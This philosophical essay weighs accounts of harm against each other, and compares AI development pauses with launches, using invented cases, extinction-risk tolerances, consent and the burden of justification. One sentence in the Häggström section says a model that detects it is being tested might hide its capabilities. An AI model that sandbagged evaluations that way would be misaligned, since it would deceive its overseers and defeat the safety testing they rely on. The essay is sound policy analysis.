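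In *Harm* (2018), De Villiers-Botha argues that this defence fails. She thinks the omission and preemption problems arise because our judgements about harm rely on unstated views about wellbeing, which the counterfactual account leaves out to stay neutral. This might help explain why missing out on golf clubs seems trivial but missing out on a cancer drug does not.

If Hanna is right, a company that voluntarily shelves a system harms patients as much as a government that forces it to, because the same patients lose the same medicine. The accelerationist therefore cannot blame governments for this harm and excuse companies. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026 would then have harmed anyone whom that model would have cured. The accelerationist can still object more strongly to the government's conduct because it involves force, but not because it does more harm.

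### Stopping someone else from helping

Hanna also describes a woman who will die without a certain medicine. Someone is bringing it to her, a thief steals it, and she dies. The thief has clearly harmed her, even though he never touched her and the disease killed her. The critic wanted to excuse regulators because the disease is responsible for the patient's death, but that reasoning would also excuse the thief.

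Immerman's worse-than-nothing account seems to capture the difference between withholding help and blocking it. My theft harmed the woman because she would have received her medicine if I had done nothing. You would not have harmed her by never setting out to bring it, since you would have done nothing to her. On this view, a government that stops a company from making a medicine may harm patients, while a company that decides not to make it does not. This is close to what the accelerationist wanted to say about force.

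However, Immerman counts only what an agent does to the victim. A legislature could argue that it did something only to the AI companies, not to the patients. The thief could likewise argue that he did something only to the courier, but hardly anyone would accept that excuse. To excuse the legislature and blame the thief, we need some other difference between them.

One difference is how close the patient was to getting the benefit. Klocksiem suggests that we tend to see a harm when something had to intervene to stop a person who was on course to be better off, and only a failure to benefit when something would have had to intervene to make them better off. The woman's medicine was already on its way. A patient hoping for a cure from a future AI system is much further from getting one, because the company has to finish the system, the system has to discover a treatment, the treatment has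 to pass its trials, and the patient has to live long enough to receive it.

Suppose that each of these four steps has an even chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The patient then has a one-in-sixteen chance of a cure. If the cure would give him 27 more years, a law that ends the project reduces his life expectancy by about 1.7 years. On Klocksiem's test, the law probably doesn't harm him. But a million patients in the same position would together lose about 1.7 million expected years of life, and a legislature should take that into account whether or not it calls the loss a harm.

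### Stopping a recovery that has already begun

Blocked recoveries are a problem for the historical account. Suppose a man is getting over pneumonia, and an enemy gives him a drug that suppresses his immune system, so he stays as ill as he was. He is no worse off than before, but the enemy has surely harmed him.

Perry tentatively extends his idea of a natural potential to such cases. Because the man's body tends to heal itself, the drug sets back his interest in recovering. If his body could not have recovered unaided, the drug would have no such potential to interfere with.

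Perry counts only potentials that belong to a being's own nature. The man with pneumonia can heal because of how his body works, whereas a patient waiting for an AI system to discover a cure depends on engineers, investors and chip factories. One could argue that the cases are alike if laboratories are already working on the cure and will finish it in two years, since the patient will then also get better as long as nobody interferes, but that similarity is not enough on Perry's account.

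The distinction is less convincing once a treatment exists. Some cancer drugs work by removing a natural brake on the immune system. Suppose one woman's immune system is destroying her tumour unaided and another's can do so only with such a drug. It would be strange if stopping the first woman's recovery harmed her but stopping the second's did not. Perry can avoid this result if the second woman already has access to the drug, because taking it away deprives her of an option. He might say the same about the stolen medicine.

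Perry also allows that failing to help can be a harm when someone with a right to help has relied on it to her detriment. This fits the surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation, since her patient has been cut open and may have turned down another surgeon. It could also apply if a law halted a drug trial whose patients had given up other treatment to take part, but a patient who has only hoped for a cure from AI has given up nothing.

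Perry's view of causation creates another difficulty. He holds that pure omissions cannot be causes, so a company that never develops a medicine cannot harm anyone. A pause is not an omission, because legislators pass a law and officials enforce it. But the law affects patients only through the absence of a medicine, and Perry might say that an absence can't cause a death. Yet the enemy's drug also works through an absence, since the man stays ill for lack of an immune response. Perry thinks cases of blocked recovery do involve a causal process, so he would need to explain why a missing immune response can be part of that process if a missing medicine cannot.

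The table applies three accounts to these cases.

| What happens | Counterfactual account | Worse-than-nothing account | Perry's historical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company cancels a medicine it was about to develop | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| A law stops the company from developing it | Harm | Harm, if the law does something to the patient | Probably no harm |
| A thief steals a medicine on its way to the patient | Harm | Harm, if the theft does something to the patient | Harm, if she already had the option of taking it |
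| An enemy's drug stops the patient's body from healing itself | Harm | Harm | Harm, if blocking a natural potential is a worsening |

### Judging a pause and a launch by the same baseline

Anyone who uses a baseline to judge a pause should use the same one to judge building. To test this, we add a dying man to the invented case of companies A and B. He has three years to live. A's system has a 10% chance of killing him and would otherwise give him 30 years, so he can expect 27 years if A builds now. The table shows how three laws would affect him and the healthy woman, compared with letting A build.

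| Person | Expected years if A builds now | A law makes both companies wait ten years | A law bans both companies permanently | A law stops only A, and B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 54 | 59 (benefit of 5) | 40 (harm of 14) | 52.8 (harm of 1.2) |
| Dying man | 27 | 3 (harm of 24) | 3 (harm of 24) | 26.4 (harm of 0.6) |

On the counterfactual account, the ten-year wait harms the man by 24 years. The same comparison implies that A's launch harms the woman by 5 years if the alternative is to wait. An accelerationist who relies on this account to condemn the pause must accept both results. If there are at least five people like her for every person like him, the wait adds more expected years than it takes away. The wait still harms the man, because a benefit to the woman does not make him better off.

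The accelerationist could instead compare the launch with a permanent ban. Both people would have better prospects with the launch than with the ban, so the accelerationist can consistently say that the ban harms both and the launch harms neither *ex ante*. If the system then killed the woman, however, she would have lost 40 years because of the launch. Also, according to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

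The last column applies the same test to A's defence that B would have built the system anyway. A company that uses this defence can't also claim that a law stopping only A would condemn the dying man, though it can consistently claim that a law binding both companies would take 24 years from him.

A critic who uses the historical account can say that a pause harms no patients and that a system that kills people harms them, provided that death counts as being worse off than before. But the account has an uncomfortable implication for finished cures. Suppose a medicine has passed its trials and a law closes the factory the night before the first delivery. A patient who needs it is as ill as he was the day before, so the law seems not to have harmed him. The critic could reply that he has lost an option, but would then have to say when he acquired it, which might be when the trials succeeded,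 when the factory opened, or when his doctor wrote the prescription.

The historical account also limits what the critic can say against A. If A launches its system and it works, A has not harmed the woman merely because waiting ten years would have been safer. To claim otherwise, the critic would have to compare the launch with what would have happened without it, and by that kind of comparison the pause harms the dying man. The accelerationist also mistakenly switches baselines by saying that the pause harms the man because he would have been cured, but the launch does not harm the woman because she is no worse off than she was the day before.

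A critic who does not want to excuse the thief could say that blocking a benefit harms someone only if the benefit already exists and is within that person's reach. On this view, closing the medicine factory harms the dying man, but pausing research on a system that might discover his medicine does not.

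## Whether exposure to a risk of catastrophe is itself a harm

A patient who dies while a law delays his cure has clearly lost something, whoever is responsible. But most of the people an AI company endangers may never lose anything, because the catastrophe may not happen. In the invented case, company A's launch has a 10% chance of killing the woman and a 90% chance of extending her life. If she survives, whether A harmed her depends on whether exposing her to the risk was itself a harm.

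*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire. If she finds out, she may become frightened and move house, but those are effects of finding out. Philosophers call a risk pure when the injury never happens and the person exposed never learns of the danger. People who lie awake worrying about AI already suffer from their worry, but the dispute is about whether the risk itself harms them.

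The answer could greatly affect who can claim compensation. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe points out that many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed. If risk counts as harm, far more people can claim compensation, and a wrongful launch like A's could give everyone alive a claim.

### An interest in not being at risk

Claire Finkelstein argues that risk is itself a harm. In a passage Rowe quotes, she writes that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", and that anyone who imposes a risk damages this interest and so lowers the victim's welfare. She also argues that, other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of injury, and that it is bad for them when their preferences are frustrated.

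Bowen replies that we normally want to avoid a risk only because we want to avoid the injury. Suppose a man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes, so he is no better off for the snow. Likewise, if the woman wants to avoid A's risk only because she wants to go on living, and she does go on living, her frustrated wish has not made her worse off. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake. The launch would then harm them but not their neighbours who only want to stay alive, and Bowen finds that difference hard to believe.

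Philosophers also disagree about whether to count the desires people actually have or those they would have if they knew all the facts. Stephen Perry, whose historical account of harm requires a worsening, objects that people can actually prefer almost anything, including danger. Oberdiek objects that the risk disappears for a fully informed person. If the woman knew that A's system would not kill her, she would have no reason to mind the launch. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this by considering what the woman would want if she knew everything relevant beforehand except the outcome. He still rejects Finkelstein's view because of the skiing example. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a similar desire-based view but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

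### Fewer safe options

John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps on the trap. He follows Joseph Raz in thinking that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options, so he holds that a risk can harm them by making some of their options unsafe. In one of his examples, a bullet narrowly misses a man who never notices it. One step to the left would have killed him, so for a moment he was not free to move safely.

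An AI catastrophe is an awkward case for this view. Someone who learns of a trap can take another path, but the woman cannot avoid A's system by moving to another town. Oberdiek could say that the launch makes all her options unsafe. A critic could answer that she can still choose between the same careers and towns, each with the same added danger, so her range of choices is as wide as before unless the system kills her.

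Bowen objects that babies and people with advanced dementia do not make autonomous choices. If someone played Russian roulette with a baby, Oberdiek's view implies that the risk alone would not harm the baby, though it might harm an adult. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, thinks the view also misdescribes what is wrong with attempted murder. The victim's complaint is that someone tried to kill him, and the options he lost hardly matter.

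Placani argues instead that a risk can harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. She mainly considers people who create a risk because they want to injure someone, and A has no such aim. She allows that reckless and negligent risks may also damage dignity, but does not work out which ones do. Bowen objects that her account makes the harm depend on whether the risk was justified. A broken arm harms an attacker even if his victim broke it in justified self-defence, so it would be odd if the risk of a broken arm harmed him only when it was unjustified.

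### Being at someone else's mercy

Other philosophers look at the relationship between the people who create a risk and the people exposed to it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who protested in 2018 against trials of self-driving taxis on their streets. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked them if they wanted to take part.

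Philosophers have tried to explain complaints like these in several ways. Aaron James holds that people have an interest in controlling the risks they face. Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver risks other people's lives and so fails to treat them as they are entitled to expect. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the underlying problem is domination, being subject to someone who can interfere with you at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. On this view, a company can wrong people by having unchecked power over their safety, even if nobody is hurt.

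Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in general. People who have no say in how others build or use a system depend on those who do and risk being dominated by them.

Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination a moral harm, but it concerns a person's standing among others more than her wellbeing, so the usual baselines cannot measure it. One advantage of an account based on domination is that B's plans do not excuse company A, because the woman is at A's mercy no matter who else might have endangered her. Her complaint would be weaker if an independent inspector could stop the launch, even if the risk stayed at 10%. But a company under strict public control might still take far too large a risk, and we cannot use the account to determine how much risk is acceptable.

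### Risks that come to nothing

The law publication *Lex Loci 2013* summarises one of Perry's arguments for denying that risk is a harm. In a deterministic universe, someone with full information would know from the start whom a danger would injure. The others suffer no setback to their health, and those who are injured are set back by the injury, not the risk. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if injuries are the sole kind of harm that deserves compensation.

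Rowe develops a similar argument with a case called Deadly Bingo. Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and knows nothing about it. The gun will fire if a machine she has built draws ball number 13 out of twenty. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so at some particular time. That time can only be while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk until Beth turns the machine on, and the result is settled once a ball comes out.

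Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come out. Someone who had this prediction and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do not set back Adam's interests, although Beth clearly wrongs him.

Rowe, Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all assume that there can be real chances even in a deterministic world. If the draw were truly random, nobody could predict it, and Adam's guardian would certainly pay to stop the machine. But she would pay because he might die, so her willingness would not show that the risk is a further harm.

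Bowen raises the problem that if we count each risk as a harm in proportion to its probability, people who suffer the same injury can have different total losses. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance, and the shock reduces wellbeing by 100. Counted this way, the first person has lost 50 and the second 25 before anything happens. If both then receive the shock, their total losses are 150 and 125.

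Finkelstein answers that if the injury occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both people lose 100 in total. But then the shock takes another 50 from the first person and 75 from the second, and it is hard to see why the same shock would be worse for the person who was in less danger. Bowen concludes that risk is not a harm, or is one in only a few cases. That seems right if harm means a loss of wellbeing, but it leaves open whether imposing the risk is wrong.

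### What the probabilities measure

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains that "risk" can mean an unwanted event that may happen, its cause, its probability, or the average loss to be expected. Probability can in turn mean a frequency, such as the proportion of 60-year-old smokers who die within a year, or how strongly someone believes that something will happen.

Finkelstein's argument works only if risks are frequencies, or at least probabilities that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Rowe explains why with another example, in which Beth aims a revolver at Adam, thinking that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. She believes there is a one-in-six chance that she will kill him when in fact there is none, and her belief cannot set back his interests.

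Nobody has measured how often systems like A's kill everyone. Companies have released many AI models and none has caused human extinction, but that record may be little evidence about a far more capable system. Estimates in expert surveys are judgements, so they do not establish that people already face the kind of risk Finkelstein means, or how large it is. Even measured frequencies might not support Finkelstein's view. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if the law requires harm, imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a crime nor grounds for a lawsuit.

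Oberdiek relies on the evidence a reasonable person would use to estimate a risk, which suits AI better because a reasonable person can judge a danger that has no statistics. But Rowe objects that such a probability still depends on someone's point of view, so it cannot close off an option as a real trap does. Showing domination doesn't require a precise probability, only that a company could endanger people and that they have no way to stop it.

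### When a risk goes up and down at once

Even if risk is not itself a harm, we need a baseline to say that somebody has imposed a risk. Placani defines risking harm as making the harm more likely, and notes that this raises the question of what to compare the likelihood with. We could ask whether a person's chance of an early death is higher than it was before (the historical baseline) or higher than it would otherwise have been (the counterfactual baseline).

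The table gives each person's chance of dying within a year in two invented cases. In the first, A deploys its system before B can deploy a more dangerous one. In the second, A's system improves a patient's treatment, but A has skipped some safety tests that it would otherwise have finished in time.

| | Risk last year | Risk this year with A's system | Risk this year if A had acted otherwise | Change since last year | Difference A made |
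|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, with B ready to build | 2 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 | Up 8 | Down 5 |
| Patient, with the tests skipped | 20 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | Down 5 | Up 5 |

The woman is safer than she would have been without A's launch, but her life is five times as dangerous as it was last year. The patient, conversely, is safer than before, but A's carelessness has added 5 in 1,000 to the risk he would otherwise have faced.

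These figures compare one year's danger with another's. If we measured instead from the day before A's launch, when the woman's prospects already included the danger from B, the launch would lower her risk on both baselines.

### How much risk is tolerable

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine that you are in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills you and the two family members with you. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

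The cases differ in three ways. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The potential benefits and harms of AI are both far larger. And the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he may endanger. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

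Häggström's point about permission is sound, but the larger stakes could also favour taking the risk. A passenger who was having a heart attack might tell the driver to jump if the only hospital was across the bridge. Bostrom thinks that people who will die of ageing are in roughly that position. Häggström's example differs because his passenger can wait safely and lose only five minutes.

Häggström accepts that nobody can reduce risk to zero. He would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that a model destroys civilisation, since crossing a street is probably more dangerous. He finds a one in a million chance harder to accept, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he considers a lot of deaths for a single product. But he does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities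 by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. He thinks a risk below this would not justify halting AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. His limit therefore depends on a counterfactual judgment about how humanity would fare without AI, and someone who expected it to do well would have reason to set a lower limit.

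Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but says it is well below the present risk, which he judged in 2025 to be at least 10%. He admits that this estimate is open to dispute. He argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and that their safety tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model that detects that it is being tested might hide its capabilities.

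He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry only about 0.06%. The risks may not be independent, since if one model turns out to be harmless, a similar one probably is too. But companies keep releasing more capable models, so a good record with earlier ones is only limited evidence that the next will be safe.

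Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. As in his criticism of Bostrom, he does not ask for every person on Earth to have a veto. But he cites Hansson's point that anything weaker than a universal veto leaves some people unable to opt out, and so is not informed consent in the medical sense.

### Judging before the outcome is known

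Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but Häggström notes that they ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. The test went ahead, although the people in charge did not yet know that the atmosphere could not ignite. Humanity also survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but survival was likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in fifty, so it is poor evidence that the decision to release it was careful enough.

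For most accidents, the law can wait until someone is hurt. A court can then hear from the victims and award damages, which gives other companies a reason to take more care. Extinction would leave no court, no claimant and no company to pay. After a launch, a court could sit only if humanity had survived, so a law that recognised only extinction itself as the harm would clear A in every trial. The prospect of paying damages for extinction would give A no reason to cut the risk from 10% to 1%.

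The argument applies only to the risk of extinction. An AI disaster that killed a million people would still leave survivors who could sue. Because extinction would leave no one to sue, we have to judge the launch *ex ante*, by people's prospects at the time.

The law can respond to a risk of catastrophe without deciding that risk is itself a harm. Rowe thinks Beth wrongs Adam whether or not the gun goes off, and a legislature could forbid a launch on similar grounds, because it endangers people without adequate reason. The law could also make companies liable for the risk itself. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's proposal to hold people liable for imposing a risk of harm on others. A company could then have to pay before a catastrophe, while the people it endangered were still alive to be compensated.

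An *ex ante* standard has to specify whose estimate of the risk counts. If it were the company's own, the most optimistic developers would face the fewest restrictions. Even if Oberdiek is wrong that risk is a harm, his reasonable person is a better choice, because outsiders can examine the evidence and dispute the estimate. A regulator could require A to submit its evidence before the launch and refuse permission if a reasonable person would still think the danger too high. Regulators similarly ask for evidence that a new medicine is safe before it goes on sale.

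## How the baseline decides who must justify what

A regulator that refuses permission until a company submits its evidence makes the company justify itself first. The company could object that in a free society the regulator should first justify stopping it from doing as it likes. Each side relies on a presumption, and the choice of baseline affects which presumption applies.

### From baseline to burden

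If a critic compares A's launch with a ten-year wait, the launch harms the healthy woman, because it leaves her with 54 expected years rather than 59. People presume that harming someone is wrong until the agent justifies it, so A must give reasons strong enough to override her claim not to be harmed. But if A persuades the critic that B would otherwise have built its own system, the launch counts as benefiting the woman by 1.2 years, and A no longer has a harm to justify.

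Another presumption, the presumption of liberty, protects freedom of action. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that legislators should leave people at liberty unless there is a special reason to coerce them. The harm principle supplies one such reason. In John Stuart Mill's version, which *Some acts really harm* quotes, preventing harm to others is the only purpose that can justify using power over people against their will. Feinberg holds that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a law, but allows that there may be others.

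A legislature that wants to stop A must therefore give its reasons first. It can argue that the launch would harm the woman, and A must then justify the harm. But if B would build in A's place, A's launch does not harm her, and on Mill's version the legislature has no good reason to stop A alone. It would need a law that binds both companies, since she would be better off if both waited.

The legislature doesn't have to prove that the system would kill anyone. Feinberg thought that the more serious a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition. He also thought that the more valuable a dangerous activity is, the more risk it is reasonable to allow.

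A law can harm people too. The dying man can expect to live 27 years if A builds now but only 3 if both companies wait. The legislature may therefore owe A a reason for coercing it and the man a reason for harming him. The table shows who must justify harm on each baseline, assuming that A would build without a law. The counterfactual rows compare people's prospects.

| Baseline | A builds now | A law makes both companies wait ten years |
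|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, if B would build without A's launch | Nobody, since both people's prospects improve | The legislature, to the man |
| Counterfactual, if both would wait without A's launch | A, to the woman | The legislature, to the man |
| Counterfactual, if nobody would ever build without A's launch | Nobody, since both people's prospects improve | The legislature, to the man |
| Historical (people's actual condition beforehand) | A, to anyone the system kills, if death counts as a worsening | Probably nobody, since the disease causes the man's decline |
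| Worse than nothing | A, to the woman, but only if B would not have built | The legislature, to the man, if the law does something to him |
| Duty | A, to anyone left worse off because it broke a duty, such as a duty to run safety tests | The legislature, only if it had a duty to let A build |
| Non-comparative | A, to anyone the system kills | The legislature, to the man, if the law causes his early death |

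On the counterfactual account, A can avoid having to justify its launch by pointing to B. The legislature must still justify its law, because the alternative to the law is always A's launch. The historical account is more favourable to the legislature, since the man's disease was already killing him. On the historical and non-comparative accounts, A cannot know before the launch whether it will owe anyone a justification. It still needs to have one ready by then, because if the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to hear it afterwards.

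The burden can decide the outcome when the arguments are close. Suppose there are five people like the woman for every one like the man. Compared with a ten-year wait, A's launch takes a total of 25 expected years from the five and gives 24 to the man, which is nearly a tie. Suppose also that a year of harm counts as much as two years of benefit. If A has to justify the launch, it fails, because the benefit is 24 years and the harm counts as 50. If the legislature has to justify the wait, it fails too, because the benefit is 25 years and the harm counts as 48. With this weighting, whoever bears the burden loses whenever there are between 2.4 and 9.6 people like the woman for each person like the man.

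The discussion so far assumes that we can identify harms before deciding what people owe each other, which Joseph Raz denies. He thinks that to say someone caused harm is already to say that they did something presumptively wrong, and that "harm" gets its precise meaning from a moral theory. Tahzib similarly argues that the harm principle is shorthand for a systematic theory and does not itself explain people's rights and duties. Holtug finds no plausible version of the principle, even when he defines harm in moral terms. If they are right, choosing a baseline is part of deciding what A and the legislature owe people, and neither side can present its baseline as a neutral starting point.

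### Consent, compensation and shared risks

Someone who has to justify a harm can appeal to the victim's consent. Perry argues that, with a few exceptions, a harm is still a harm when the victim consents to it. A patient who agrees to an amputation still loses a leg, but the surgeon can justify removing it.

Consent is harder to obtain for a technology that affects everyone. Häggström thinks the closest case ethicists have studied is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. Giving everyone a veto over such projects would, in his view, end the technological progress that has made societies rich, while a vote would leave a minority who had not agreed.

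Giving everyone a veto also requires a default, which is the course that goes ahead when people disagree. If A needs everyone's consent to launch, the woman can stop it by refusing, but if a legislature needs everyone's consent to delay A, the dying man can stop the delay. A rule of unanimous consent therefore protects the default, and we still have to decide what the default should be.

Compensation is another possible answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why we should not let people do anything to others as long as they pay for it afterwards. One of his objections is that if the law let anyone break your arm for a fee, you would be afraid even if you were sure of being paid, and nobody would compensate people who were afraid but never attacked. Another is that paying victims only enough to cover their loss leaves the whole profit with the person who harmed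 them, whereas they could have bargained for a share in a voluntary deal. An AI company that only compensated people for the danger would likewise keep gains that those people might have demanded in exchange for their agreement.

Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity must compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. For example, if a community forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, it should help pay for his transport. But Nozick has in mind activities that most people engage in and that matter a great deal in their lives. Building superintelligence is not one of them, so A would have a weak claim to compensation. The dying man loses far more, but the law doesn't forbid him to do anything.

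A could not compensate anyone after extinction. It could pay people before the launch, but a payment is worth little to someone who dies the next day. Most of its value would go to the people who survived, who need it least. To make up for the risk, a payment would have to improve the woman's life as much as five more years would, and reach her early enough for her to enjoy it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may be such a system, since drivers endanger one another but all get to travel.

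The risks of frontier AI are much less reciprocal. Douglas and colleagues distinguish people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. A's directors are in all three groups. The woman is exposed and may benefit, but she has no part in the decision and imposes no comparable danger on the directors. A could still say that its launch works to her advantage because she can expect 54 years rather than 40. She could answer that a system in which both companies waited would give her 59. We therefore need a baseline to apply Hansson's test, even though the test does not require us to decide first whether A has harmed her.

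### Rescue and pure benefit

A company might also argue that it does more good than harm. Seana Shiffrin accepts this defence only in some cases. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* explains, she thinks we may generally cause someone a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but generally not to give them a pure benefit, meaning one that does not come from preventing a harm. For example, you may burn a man's arm without his consent to keep his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may burn it to make him extremely attractive.

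In Shiffrin's main example, a rich man called Wealthy can share his fortune with strangers only by flying over them in a balloon and dropping gold bricks. One brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who keeps the brick. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky is entitled to damages, even if the bricks were very unlikely to hit anyone. By contrast, a drowning swimmer should not demand damages from a rescuer who breaks her arm while pulling her out.

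The cases might differ because the swimmer would have agreed to the broken arm and Unlucky might not have. Shiffrin replies that they would still differ if both were equally likely to agree. A falling brick could also easily have killed Unlucky, so perhaps we blame Wealthy for his recklessness and not for giving a benefit by harmful means. That recklessness makes the example a weaker test of Shiffrin's principle but a closer match for an AI launch.

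Shiffrin's principle also implies that almost any child could claim damages from its parents, because conceiving a child does not rescue it from anything and every life contains some pain. Shiffrin accepts this and thinks it helps explain why parents have to support their children. Anyone who finds this implication absurd has a reason to doubt the principle.

If we accept the principle, we have to decide whether a longer life through AI would be a rescue or a pure benefit. A cure would rescue the dying man. Shiffrin counts death as a harm unless the person rationally wills it, so a medicine that stops the healthy woman from dying of cancer at seventy would spare her a harm too, even though she has 40 years ahead of her and another 20 might look like a pure benefit. A drug that made her cleverer would be a pure benefit. But every extension of life postpones a death, so if postponing death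 is always a rescue, a treatment that lets people live for 1,400 years is as much a rescue as an antibiotic.

Even if the medicine is a rescue, that may not justify the launch. A rescuer may break someone's arm to save their life because a broken arm is the lesser harm. A, however, risks killing the woman now to spare her from dying in 40 years, and dying now would be the greater harm to her. A can therefore argue only that a 10% chance of the greater harm is better for her than the certainty of the lesser one.

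A rescuer should also use the safest method available, so someone who could throw the swimmer a rope should not break her arm to save her. If both companies can wait, the woman can have the same medicine at a 2% risk, so an immediate launch is a poor way to rescue her. The man cannot wait, and he could be asked for his consent. The argument from rescue would be strong if A could treat him without endangering anyone else, but the launch endangers them both, and curing him does not protect her from any harm.

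### Whether the burden depends on harm at all

Ben Bradley thinks every existing account of harm fails badly, and concludes that the concept is too messy for serious ethics. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes his view that the concept deserves to "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If he is right, we should not assign the burden of justification by asking who harms whom.

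Rights could take the baseline's place. Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian on the pavement. The pedestrian never notices, but on several plausible accounts the driver has wronged him, whether or not she has harmed him. One could likewise say that A owes the woman a justification because it endangers her life without her permission, whatever B might have done. The dying man would have no such claim against the legislature unless he had a right to the medicine.

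This still requires a baseline because, as Placani observes, a claim about added danger needs one, and A could again point to B's riskier system. We could avoid the comparison by saying that A violates the woman's right whenever its system might kill her. But a right against every such risk would also forbid driving, so we would need to say which risks are too large. Appealing to rights is most helpful after a death. If A's system kills the woman, A has killed her without her consent and owes a defence, whatever would otherwise have happened.

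Johansson and Risberg think Bradley gives up too soon. On their account, to harm someone is simply to affect their wellbeing adversely. In one of their cases, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The counterfactual account implies that he did not harm Batman, but he obviously affected Batman's wellbeing adversely. They compare this to a stock market crash, which can damage the economy even if something else would have done as much damage.

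Johansson and Risberg don't define "adversely affect" and rely on our ordinary grasp of it. That seems good enough for tear gas, and for a launch that has killed someone. It is less helpful before the launch, when A offers the woman a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of a longer life. Johansson and Risberg consider it a virtue of their account that it leaves unclear cases unclear, but this is the case in which A and the legislature most need to know who bears the burden of justification.

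*Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) rejects several arguments for giving up the concept of harm, including that the concept is defective and that harm does not matter morally. Even so, harm might matter less than the presumption requires. Bradley himself says that a theory should make harm the sort of thing that moral restrictions could sensibly forbid. Rabenberg accepts this only if a "restriction" means some moral reason not to do harm. Such a reason can be weighed against others, but it does not follow that the person who does harm should lose when the reasons are evenly balanced. The presumption needs a further argument, such as Quinn's claim that our right against being harmed is stronger than our right to be helped.

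### Comparing results without a presumption

Others think we should compare the expected results of each policy and choose the best, with no presumption on either side. Bostrom's claim that there is no risk-free baseline encourages this approach. It also fits the common assumption in decision theory that we can measure harms and benefits on a single scale. On such a scale, taking five years of life from someone counts the same as failing to give her five more.

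A 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests why we might distrust baselines. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same certain result was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. The outcomes were identical, but the first description presented them as lives gained and the second as lives lost. The choice of baseline might similarly affect whether people think a pause in AI development kills patients or merely fails to save them.

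A single scale can still give losses more weight than gains. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a version that sets a zero point, usually the status quo, and counts a loss from that point as worse than an equal gain is good. This would reproduce the presumption against harming, but the extra weight would depend on the baseline, because moving the zero point can turn losses into gains. The notes leave open whether such a model describes anything more than our psychology.

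Comparing results without a presumption suits a legislature better than a company, because a legislature is supposed to consider everyone. But it can require great precision. In the example with five people like the woman for each one like the man, waiting is better by one expected year if A's system has a 10% risk. If the risk is 9%, an early launch takes 22 expected years from the five and gives the man 24.3, so launching is better. Nobody can measure the danger of an unprecedented system to within a percentage point. With a presumption, we can still decide what to do when the estimates are too rough, but we first have to determine which side should have the benefit of the doubt.

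The comparison also leaves out who may decide. Even if a launch would produce slightly more expected years in total, it doesn't follow that A may take the gamble for everybody. The total also doesn't show that the losses and gains fall on different people. A defender of the comparison could give extra weight to people who lose or who had no say, but that would bring back much of what the presumption was meant to protect.

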